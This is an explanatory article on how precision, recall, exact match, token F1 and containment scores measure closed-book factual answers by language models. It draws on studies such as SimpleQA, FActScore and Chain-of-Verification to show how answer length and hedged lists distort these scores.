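# Precision and recall failures of closed-book language models on factual questions, and how evaluation scores hide them

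## What closed-book answering is and how precision and recall are counted

In closed-book question answering, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next) answers factual questions without documents, a search engine or other tools. It has to rely on its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its numerical weights during training. Researchers use the task to measure how much factual knowledge a model has stored and how often it makes false statements.

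Evaluators mark a reply by comparing it with a gold answer, which is a reference answer together with its accepted variants. For example, the gold answer to "Which countries make up the Benelux union?" is Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. One model's reply, "Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France and Germany", includes all three countries and two that do not belong. Another model's reply, "Luxembourg", is correct but incomplete.

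Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gave. If we count countries, the five-country reply has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/3, while "Luxembourg" has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/3. A recall-heavy failure has high recall but low precision, so the reply includes the right answer among wrong ones. A precision-heavy failure has high precision but low recall, so what the reply includes is right but much is missing. Either label can also describe a model whose replies tend to fail in that way.

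### The closed-book exam

The term "closed-book" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Most question-answering systems at the time either received a passage containing the answer or searched a collection of documents for one. The three Google researchers compared a searching system to a student in an open-book exam, and their own to a student who must memorise the material beforehand. They further trained T5, a Google language model, in sizes from 220 million to about 11 billion parameters, on questions and answers without the documents.

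Larger versions scored better on all three question sets tested. On Natural Questions, a set drawn from web searches, the best model scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for the strongest document-searching system in the comparison. On WebQuestions, also drawn from web searches, the model scored slightly higher than that system, at 42.8% to 42.4%.

These percentages came from exact match, which scores a reply 1 if it equals a gold answer after some tidying of the text, and 0 otherwise. Roberts and colleagues suspected that this rule was too strict for a model that writes its own answers, so they read 150 Natural Questions replies marked wrong. Twenty were right but phrased differently. Another 20 were right but missing from the gold answers. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about where the United States launches space shuttles was "florida", and the model had named a launch pad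 at the Kennedy Space Center. Seventeen were replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source article. After removing unanswerable questions and correcting for the other errors, the researchers estimated the model's accuracy at 57.8%. The sample is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points from the exact-match score.

Roberts and colleagues had trained T5 to produce only the answer, which left little room for a second candidate. Current systems often write more than the question requires, as Haas, Yona and colleagues observed in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 hard questions for testing models without tools. Most scoring problems start with this extra text.

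### Scores that count words

The usual word-based scores, exact match and F1 over words, are older than closed-book testing. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported both for *SQuAD*, a reading test of 107,785 questions in which every answer was a stretch of text in an accompanying Wikipedia passage. Researchers later applied both scores to questions without a passage. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as the two widely used measures for such questions, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, made F1 its default for closed-book Natural Questions.

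The official SQuAD scoring script, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts, first normalises both texts. It puts them in lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", removes surplus spaces, and splits what remains into words, or tokens. Deleted punctuation leaves no space behind, so "Jean-Luc" becomes "jeanluc" and no longer matches "Jean Luc". The basic scores are then:

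- Exact match = 1 if the normalised reply equals a gold answer, otherwise 0.
- Containment = 1 if a gold answer appears anywhere in the reply, otherwise 0.
- Token precision (P) = words shared by reply and gold answer ÷ words in the reply.
- Token recall (R) = words shared by reply and gold answer ÷ words in the gold answer.
- Token F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if they share no word.

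A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in both texts, so "Sweden, Sweden" has a token precision of 1/2 against the gold answer "Sweden". If a question has several gold answers, the script keeps the best score, then averages over all questions.

The SQuAD script does not include containment, and its details vary between studies. Under plain substring matching, a reply of "Nigeria" passes when the gold answer is "Niger". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) rejects that rule as too permissive for its main results and requires the gold answer to appear as a complete word or phrase. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, also matches whole words, but in either direction, so a reply that is only part of the gold answer passes too. Tran points out that a reply of "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" passes when the gold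 answer is Edward Hopper, which no choice of word boundary can fix.

In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how the scores differ. The gold answer is "Sweden", and they compare the replies "Sweden" and "The country is Sweden". The table adds two longer replies and applies the SQuAD normalisation to all four.

| Reply | Words after normalisation | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Exact match | Containment |
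|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| The country is Sweden | 3 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden, or possibly Norway or Denmark | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer I am fairly sure about is Sweden | 8 | 1/8 | 1/1 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues give "The country is Sweden" a score of 0.40 instead of 0.50. Counting "the" produces this result by lowering precision to 1/4, so the treatment of an article can change a score by a fifth.

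All four replies contain the gold answer, so all four pass containment and have full token recall. Their F1 therefore depends only on length, and for a one-word gold answer in a reply of n words it equals 2/(n + 1). The third reply is a hedged answer, one that expresses doubt or offers more than one candidate, and two of its three candidates are wrong. The last reply also expresses a little doubt but names only Sweden. Its F1 is still lower than that of the three-country hedge, 0.22 against 0.29, because it is two words longer. Both score 0 on exact match, as does the plain sentence "The country is Sweden". None of these scores singles out the one reply that offers wrong countries. Wording also affects scores outside invented examples. In a test of memory for long conversations, Chen and colleagues raised one model's average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9% by changing only the instruction on how to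 answer.

Token recall can mislead as well. Roberts and colleagues found correct replies that had been marked wrong. One gave an actress's full name, "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", where the gold answer was "kate mulgrew". The two share one word, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. "Kate Winslet", a different person, would have an F1 of 0.50.

### Four things to count

A precision figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted. The survey *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) defines precision as the number of correctly predicted words divided by the number of words in the reply. Other researchers use the term for the share of list items, factual claims, or attempted questions that are correct.

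Token F1 calculates precision over the **words in a reply**. In "The country is Sweden", the words "country" and "is" lower precision, though neither makes the reply less true. Low word precision may therefore mean just that the model wrote a full sentence, or it may mean that the model named three countries, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

**Items in a list.** Only the entries in a list are scored, so the wording around them doesn't matter. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) has 9,045 questions, written by 44 annotators, with three to ten correct entries each. It pairs every item in the reply with at most one item in the gold list. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's replies, then decides whether each pair agrees. Items left unpaired count as wrong, as France and Germany would in the Benelux reply. Some questions also ask for details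 about each entry, such as who received an award and whether the nominee won, but an entry and its details still get a single verdict.

Recall over items depends just as much on how the gold list divides up the answers. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024), a study of models that answer with the help of documents, scores a reply by the fraction of gold answers it contains. In its worked example, the gold answers are the Pacific Ocean, the Gulf of California and the Sea of Cortez, and a reply with the first two names gets 2/3. But the Gulf of California and the Sea of Cortez are the same body of water, so the reply loses a third of its recall for omitting a synonym.

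When a model writes a long answer, evaluators can split it into separate statements and check each one. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ask a model for all the facts it knows about a person, place or thing, written as triples of subject, relation and object. Precision is the share of the model's triples that follow from a collection of reference texts. Recall is the share of facts taken from those texts (about 110 for each person, place or thing) that follow from what the model wrote. A model can get high precision by saying little, and Giordano and Razniewski note that three earlier methods for checking long answers, FActScore, LongFact and VeriScore, measure only precision.

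Both of their figures depend on the texts they collected. They supplement each Wikipedia article with up to 20 web documents, and they estimate that a collection of 20 holds only 41% of the information in a collection of 200. A true triple that the texts do not mention counts against precision. When they submitted facts taken from Wikipedia, 91.5% passed, so a model that made no errors would probably still score below 100%. Only 2.2% of facts with the wrong object swapped in passed. Low claim precision is therefore a far more reliable sign of false statements than low word precision, although some of the rejected claims may be true ones that the evaluators could not confirm.

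**Questions attempted.** A model can also decline to answer, which is called abstention, and precision can then be calculated over the questions it attempts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each. A judge model marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The share of all questions answered correctly serves as recall, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which the paper calls "correct given attempted", serves as precision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, attempted 65.0% of the questions and got 28.9% of the whole set right, so its precision was 28.9/65.0, or 44.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 99.0% and got 38.2% of the set right, so it gave more correct answers than Claude but also many more wrong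 ones.

Wei and colleagues call the two measures "similar to (but not exactly the same as) recall and precision". They differ partly because each reply receives a single grade. For a question whose answer is the footballer Wout Weghorst, they mark "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" incorrect, although counting each name separately would give that reply a precision of 1/2 and full recall.

Precision over attempts also compares models on different questions, because each model is scored only on the questions it answers. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports that in its own runs of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions when asked without further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Claude's precision would therefore be based on about 180 questions and Gemini's on about 980. A change in how often a model answers can affect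 both kinds of error at once. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers as a result.

The precision of the three-country reply from the Sweden example depends heavily on the unit counted. It is 1/6 over words and 1/3 over items. Under the SimpleQA grades, the whole reply is one incorrect attempt, so it counts as zero toward the share of attempts that are correct. Precision over claims depends on whether "possibly Norway" makes a claim that could be false.

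### What should count against a reply

Evaluators broadly agree that a reply should earn credit for the right answer, but they disagree about which additions or omissions should lower its score. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) rank eight classes of reply. They place an answer with accurate extra detail just below a perfect one, then a partial answer, and below that an answer that combines the right content with something false. If asked for three European cities, a model that names only two ranks higher than one that names three and adds a city from another continent. They allow that some applications may call for a different ordering of partial answers and accurate but overlong ones.

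On the Benelux question, the ranking puts "Luxembourg" above the five-country reply. Containment and F1 scores both reverse that order. Checking the reply for each gold country gives "Luxembourg" 1/3 and the longer reply full marks, while F1 over items gives them 0.50 and 0.75. Even a single benchmark can have more than one scoring rule. For SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues combine the two measures into an F1, while Epoch AI reports the share of questions answered correctly and, since August 2026, has told models to guess.

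Much of the disagreement depends on who will use the answer. A reader who can check five countries in a minute loses little from the two wrong ones and gets the full set. A reader who copies the list into a document also copies two errors, with no sign of which entries are wrong. Answering only "Luxembourg" would avoid those errors, but the reader couldn't tell that two countries were missing.

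## The case for crediting any reply that contains the right answer

A closed-book test should measure whether a model has stored a fact. The wording of the reply depends mainly on how the developer trained the model and what instructions it received. Chat models answer in sentences, and people tend to prefer fuller answers, but the gold answers in Natural Questions average about two words. On this view, a model that writes "London" and one that gives the same answer in a full sentence have stored the same fact and should get the same mark.

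Exact match and F1 do not score all correct replies alike, as the replies about Sweden showed, and F1 falls further when a model adds something true. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), Adlakha and colleagues discuss a question about where the band One Direction are from, with the gold answer "London, England". GPT-3.5 replied "One Direction are from London, England", then mentioned Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The researchers accept the whole reply as correct. The first part alone has an F1 of 0.50, but the true addition lowers it to 0.36.

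Open questions are also hard to answer correctly by luck. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. An open question has no options, so a model that produces the right name has very probably learned it somewhere. Checking whether a reply contains the right answer also takes very little computation, and anyone who repeats the check on the same replies will get the same score.

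Exact match penalizes models that write sentences much more heavily than models that give only the answer, so it can rank models incorrectly. This makes the choice of score more important.

### Regrading by hand

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues measured the difference. They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten of the systems searched documents. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT answering closed-book, once from the question alone and once after seeing 64 example questions with their answers. Two of the researchers graded every answer by hand. They could use a search engine, but they did not know which system had written an answer or whether it was the gold answer. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed.

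The table gives the results for InstructGPT and for two of the searching systems, DPR and EMDR².

| System | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) | Hand grading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

The closed-book model, tested with and without examples, took the bottom two places when systems were ranked by exact match. Under hand grading, the version that had seen examples came first, ahead of every system that could look things up. Across all 12 systems, the hand-graded ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking by exact match and 0.37 with the ranking by F1 (1 would mean the same order).

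The two InstructGPT rows come from the same weights and therefore the same stored facts. The examples raised exact match by 21.3 points but the hand-graded score by only 4.4, so most of the gain in exact match came from a change in answer format.

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that exact match rejected but the graders accepted. Half (50.3%) gave the gold answer in different words. Another 20.6% answered list-style questions whose gold answers were incomplete, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers. For example, one gold answer named the K'iche as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the right answer was Mestizos.

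Containment would credit only some of these. It would pass "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the gold answer is "1995", and answers of that type made up 10.1% of the 493. It would still fail "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" when the gold answer is "B. R. Ambedkar", and "Jicheng", a former name of Beijing, when it is "Peking". The 10.1% is probably too low for chat models, since most of the systems in the sample gave short answers. Even so, the regrading is much stronger evidence against exact match than for containment.

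Better gold answers narrowed the gap between automatic scores and hand grading. The researchers repeated the exercise with seven of the systems on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, an older test whose gold answers are patterns that allow for variations in wording. The automatic score averaged 9.9 points below hand grading, compared with about 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. Scoring with the patterns also ranked the systems in the same order as hand grading, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

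### Agreement with human readers

Adlakha and colleagues tested containment and token recall. They gave four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) questions, each with a handful of passages from a search, and told them to answer from the passages. For the human grading they used 100 questions from each of three question sets, all ones for which the search had found the right passage. Graduate students judged 961 of the 1,200 replies correct and 239 incorrect.

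Exact match passed just 22% of the correct replies. Their average F1 was 0.45, while their average token recall was 0.85. The researchers examined 448 replies that the students had judged correct but that had an F1 of 0.3 or less. Of these, 60.81% were simply more elaborate than the gold answer. One question asked at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. Alpaca named the Ars Nova Theater in a sentence that repeated the question and added the composer's name and the city. After normalisation the sentence has 20 words, three of which are in the gold answer, so its F1 is only 6/23, or 0.26, although it passes containment. Another 10.81% of the replies answered open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, for which comparing words is unlikely to settle whether a reply is correct.

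Token recall also agreed best with the students' verdicts among the word-based scores. Its rank correlation with them was 60.0 (100 is perfect agreement), compared with 52.5 for containment, 47.3 for F1 and 27.3 for exact match. GPT-4 as a judge reached 67.5. Containment, which gives no partial credit, was only about five points ahead of F1.

The choice of score again changed the ranking. On Natural Questions, FiD, a small system trained to give short answers, scored 46.6% on exact match, while Llama-2 scored 0.6%. Llama-2 led on token recall, 59.3% to 54.5%. Some of that lead may come from length alone, because a longer reply is more likely to include the right words.

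Applying these correlations to closed-book answers requires some care, because the students judged only the part of a reply that answered the question. If a model said that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and added its population, the population did not affect the verdict. Extra text doesn't affect token recall either, so part of the metric's agreement with the students follows from their instructions. A reader who also objected to a false population figure would agree with token recall less.

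Four in five replies in the sample were also correct, so a lenient score had few chances to credit a wrong one. Token recall was more lenient than F1 on the incorrect replies, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.10. The researchers did not analyse wrong replies that passed, on the grounds that exact match and F1 rarely pass them, but that reasoning doesn't cover token recall. Undeserved passes would matter much more on a hard closed-book set such as SimpleQA, where GPT-4o answered fewer than two in five questions correctly.

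The passages also make a difference. In a separate sample where the models had the right passage, the students found that it fully supported 85.3% of replies. A model answering from memory has no passage to keep its additions accurate, so we can't assume that the rest of the sentence is mostly harmless. The finding about form still applies, since the InstructGPT results show that exact match rejects correct sentences in closed-book answering too.

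### Newer models, longer answers

Recent studies have found the same sensitivity to length. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 18.7% to 52.9% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, by changing the model's instructions. The lowest score came from one published paper's instructions and the highest from a request for terse answers. The instructions from the paper that introduced LoCoMo gave 36.1%, so two teams could in good faith test the same model with different published instructions and report scores 17 points apart.

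The researchers attribute the entire difference to length. They report only F1 for this comparison, so a few answers may also have become more or less accurate. Still, a 34-point change is very large for this benchmark. When the same team used a judge model to compare memory systems on LoCoMo, the best and worst were 22 points apart. The models and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but a difference in prompts could easily hide a real difference between systems.

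Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) found that scores can move in opposite directions, so a change that improves a model's answers can look harmful on F1. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, they asked four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events and supplied up to five documents that supported the answer. The models were told to give the shortest correct answer, but their answers grew longer as documents were added, and exact match and F1 drifted down. Token recall did not fall. When the added documents came from different genres, token recall and the share of answers that a judge model marked correct both rose. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 72.6% with one document to 87.8% with five.

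The agreement between token recall and the judge is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge was instructed to accept the gold answer "among a short list of items" and, when in doubt, to accept any reply in which the gold answer appeared. It would therefore tend to agree with a score based only on how much of the gold answer appears in the reply. The drop in exact match and F1 as answers lengthened does not depend on the judge, but the evidence that the longer answers were no less correct does. The study also can't show how closed-book answers behave. Its questions are about fictional events, so without documents the models got at most 4% of them right.

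Containment can also reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the gold answer. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) reports both containment and a judge model's verdicts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after further training to store new facts in its weights. The trained model scored 69.1% on containment and 88.4% with the judge. When it could also retrieve documents, the figures were 78.1% and 90.0%. The gap comes partly from mismatches such as a gold answer of "6" when the model writes "six".

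Documents appear to help by 9.0 points under containment and by 1.6 points under the judge, probably because a model given documents copies their wording, while a model answering from memory uses its own. If so, containment underrates closed-book answers more than document-based ones, even though its supporters want a score that ignores wording.

Names cause the same problem. *ConvMem* (2026) adopts substring matching because exact match rejects answers such as "Kelly Osbourne" when the gold answer is "Kelly Lee Osbourne". But a plain substring test would also reject this answer, since neither name contains the other, while token recall would score it 2/3.

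### Wrong replies that pass

The main objections to containment concern replies that it wrongly accepts. The next table uses four examples to compare plain substring matching, whole-word matching, and whole-word matching applied only to the model's final answer.

| Reply | Gold answer | Plain substring | Whole words | Whole words, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Niger | Pass | Fail | Fail |
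| Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | Edward Hopper | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the final answer is just "Norman Rockwell" |
| Working that mentions "5 apples", then a final answer of 8 | 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sweden, Norway or Denmark | Sweden | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Whole-word matching deals with the first example. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* gives some idea of how common such accidents are, because it scores the same 396 replies from a small model both ways. The plain rule passed 41 replies (10.35%) and the whole-word rule passed 35 (8.84%), so about one pass in seven depended on text inside a longer word, although some of these matches may have been harmless, such as plurals. When the researchers overwrote part of the model's internal state, it almost stopped giving right answers. The plain rule then passed 1.01% of replies and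 the whole-word rule 0.25%, so three-quarters of the remaining passes depended on text inside a longer word. Accidental matches make up more of the score when a model is rarely right.

A reply that mentions the right name only to reject it, as in the second example, still passes, and Tran's results show how much such replies can distort a score. In those experiments, a user responds to a wrong answer, sometimes by supplying the right one. Mistral-7B often repeated the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, sometimes only to disagree with it. On 139 questions that the model had already got wrong twice, the user presented the right answer as a retrieved note. Whole-word containment marked 71% of the resulting replies correct, compared with 25% when a language model graded the full replies.

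Tran recommends a matcher that rejects negated mentions. Such mentions may be much rarer in ordinary closed-book questions, where the user has not suggested a name. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) reports a hand check of 200 replies to short factual questions in which substring matching was right every time, so its true error rate there is probably below about 1.5%. However, the models followed instructions to give only the answer. Exact match would also have worked well on most such replies, so the audit supports substring matching in the conditions where evaluators need it least.

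Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves far more text in which the gold answer can appear by accident. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives the example of a gold answer of "5" matching a line of working that says "5 apples remain after step 2". That study searches the working to see how early an answer appears, and it limits the risk of accidental matches by counting only problems the model solved.

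An ordinary test has no such safeguard. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MEMLENS*, a test of memory for conversations with images, that substring matching favors wordy models and inflates scores when the reasoning happens to mention the reference answer. Some of the test's questions offer two options, so a model that discusses both will mention the right one whichever it chooses. The researchers use a judge model for their main results.

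Evaluators can avoid most of this by having the model mark its final answer and scoring only that part. In *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), models answering closed-book questions write their reasoning in one block and their answer in another, and the scoring program compares only the answer block with the gold answer and its variants. This prevents false matches with numbers in the reasoning and, if the answer block contains only the chosen name, with most names the model rejected.

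Extraction, however, reintroduces a small test of format, since a model can give the right answer without marking it. The scorer in *Learning to Remember* (2026) extracts a boxed answer if there is one and otherwise uses the entire reply, so it may score one model on a single word and another on several paragraphs. Extraction also does not make up for loose matching. The same scorer accepts any reply that contains the gold answer or is contained in it, and it ignores word boundaries, so a reply of "5" would pass when the gold answer is "1945".

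Crediting any reply that contains the right answer also leaves the rest of the reply unscored. Fan and colleagues separately checked the reasoning of one of their trained models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions. About 15% of the factual claims in that reasoning lacked support in the evaluator's evidence. Those claims matter to someone who reads the whole reply, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the model has stored the requested fact.

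Neither whole-word matching nor extraction stops a model from getting credit by listing several candidates. If it writes "Sweden, Norway or Denmark" in the answer block, each name is a complete word, so the reply matches if any of the three is correct. More generally, adding a sentence to a reply can never lower its containment score or its token recall.

A model can raise its containment score by giving several answers to each question. Suppose its first choice is right on 40 questions out of 100, its second on another 20 and its third on another 10. It scores 40% if it gives only its first choice and 70% if it always gives all three, although its knowledge is the same. Its precision, the share of the answers it gives that are right, falls from 40% to 23% (70 out of 300).

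A supporter of containment can reply that the 70% is real knowledge, because a model that had learned nothing could not have connected each of those questions with the right answer. This is a fair defence if the score is meant to measure what the weights contain, but it is weaker if the score is meant to predict whether a user will come away with the right answer, because the user still has to choose between three countries.

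Evaluators also can't solve the problem of models listing guesses by banning lists. Adlakha and colleagues found that questions in Natural Questions often have several correct answers, such as the states in a region, while each gold answer names only one. A rule against lists would fail the reply "Vermont and Maine" even when both states are correct. To tell a list of correct answers from a list of guesses, an evaluator has to check every name in it.

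## The case for counting every wrong item against the reply

Anyone who runs a containment check already has the right answer, but the person who asked the question usually does not. If a model gives that person five names and one is right, they cannot tell which one, and each of the other four is a false statement they may believe. On this view, a wrong item is an error even when the reply also contains the right one, and every wrong item should lower the score.

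In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) put 56 questions like "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" to Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat. The model gave an average of 0.55 correct names and 3.93 wrong ones per question, so a name picked at random from its lists would have been right about 12% of the time. The lists contained only about 31 correct names in total, so at least 25 of the 56 must have had none.

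The wrong names are also hard to spot, because a model that gets a fact wrong tends to produce something plausible, such as a real politician from another city.

### A threefold difference in precision

The same study contains a clear example of a recall-heavy failure. Dhuliawala and colleagues took 418 factual questions with short answers from *MultiSpanQA* (Li, Vasardani and colleagues, 2022), a set of 6,536 questions whose answers have several parts. They removed the Wikipedia passage that originally came with each question to make the test closed-book. One of the 418 questions asks who invented the first printing press and in what year, and the gold answer is Johannes Gutenberg and 1450.

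The score counts answer items, such as names or dates. Li and colleagues pool the items from all questions before calculating precision and recall, so one very long reply can lower precision more than several short ones. They define an exact version of the score and a looser one that gives partial credit for overlapping text. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not say which they used. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, assumes the exact version.

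| Model and method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Wrong items per 100 gold items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, question only | 13 | 40 | 20 | about 270 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, told to think step by step | 11 | 37 | 17 | about 300 |
| Llama 65B, with example answers | 40 | 38 | 39 | 57 |
| Llama 65B, Chain-of-Verification (joint) | 50 | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Llama 65B, Chain-of-Verification (factored) | 50 | 46 | 48 | 46 |

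Llama 2 70B Chat and Llama 65B with examples found almost the same share of the right answers. A score based on recall alone would put the chat model slightly ahead, although it gave nearly five times as many wrong items.

The comparison does not show why precision differed, because the models differed in several ways. Llama 65B is an older model without chat training, and it was given example questions with their answers, which showed it how much to write. The chat model was given only the question and an instruction to list the answers separated by commas. It still added extra text, so the researchers used a separate program to pick out the names. Such a program could also pick up a name that the model mentioned but did not give as an answer, which would understate the chat model's precision.

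The gap between the two models was much smaller on the birthplace questions, where the chat model's precision was 12% and Llama 65B's was 17%. So the threefold difference is weak evidence about the effect of chat training, though it is still good evidence that two sets of replies can match on recall and differ greatly on precision.

### Checking a draft before answering

Chain-of-Verification, the method in the last two rows of the table, is a closed-book way to remove wrong items from a draft. The same model carries out all four steps, which Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate with a question to ChatGPT about politicians born in New York.

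1. The model drafts an answer. ChatGPT's list began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions. ChatGPT gave Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers. The new list kept Trump, dropped the other two and added Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

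In the joint version, the model writes the checking questions and answers them in one pass with the draft in the prompt, so it can repeat a mistake from the draft. The factored version puts each question in a separate prompt that leaves the draft out. On MultiSpanQA, this raised Llama 65B's precision from 40% to 50% and its recall from 38% to 46%. These rows are easier to compare than the first and third because they use the same model and differ only in the prompting.

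The form of the question also affects precision. On a harder set of list questions, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested.

The method's measured effect depends on whether the score counts wrong items. On the birthplace questions, a version that answered the checking questions without the draft reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question and correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Precision rose from 17% to 36%, but a score that counted only correct names would fall by about a third.

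It also weakens the defence that a long list of guesses shows what a model has stored. About 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Recalling where a named politician was born is probably easier than listing politicians born in a city. Still, the model often listed names despite having stored the facts that ruled them out.

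*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its own answers, may confirm a wrong answer when the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date. Even after checking, nearly two-thirds of the names on the birthplace lists were wrong.

### From lists to paragraphs

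A paragraph has no ready-made items to count, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A reply's score is the fraction of its facts that a chosen source supports. A model's FActScore is the average score of its replies, excluding those in which it declined to answer.

Sentences are too large a unit for counting wrong items. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A rule that fails any text with an error would give the same mark to a biography with one false detail and to one that is almost entirely invented.

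Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

| System | Replied (%) | Facts per reply | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 85.8 | 34.7 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 90.7 | 40.8 | 71.5 |

These numbers come from 2023 systems and are of historical interest. At the time, a fluent biography from ChatGPT contained about 14 facts that received no credit. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned, and all three systems made more errors later in a reply.

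Some facts lost credit without being false, because annotators could also mark a fact irrelevant. The published percentages show that irrelevant facts lowered the score just as unsupported ones did. They account for about a quarter of the lost marks for ChatGPT but more than half for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Such text might annoy a reader without misleading them.

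Later methods kept the same basic design. SAFE (2024) checks claims with web searches instead of Wikipedia alone. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both earlier methods try to verify everything, including opinions and figures of speech. They also found that SAFE split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so a single mistake could count several times.

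VeriScore extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, using the surrounding sentences to make each claim clear on its own. It searches Google for each claim, and a judge model uses up to ten results to decide whether the claim is supported. Human raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. VeriScore's F1@K score combines precision with a rough substitute for recall, based on a target number of supported claims.

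VeriScore is still in regular use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds it up by training a single model to extract and check all claims together, and *ElementCheck* (2026) compares a newer method against both versions.

### True items marked wrong

Counting wrong items is only fair if the evaluator can recognise the right ones. The gold answers in Natural Questions often leave some out. Li and colleagues found that the gold answer for the countries on the Danube listed only nine of the ten, so a model that correctly named all ten would have had a precision of 9/10. When annotators rechecked the questions for MultiSpanQA, they changed the gold items in 22% of cases, although some of these changes only adjusted where a name began or ended.

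Rechecking did not remove the problem for closed-book use, because the gold items still come from one passage that the model never sees. But missing answers are very unlikely to explain the chat model's low precision. For every 100 gold items, it gave about 308 items, of which 40 were right. To match Llama 65B's 40% precision, about 83 more of those items would have to be right. The gold lists would have to be missing almost as many answers as they contain, and the chat model would have to have given nearly all of the missing ones.

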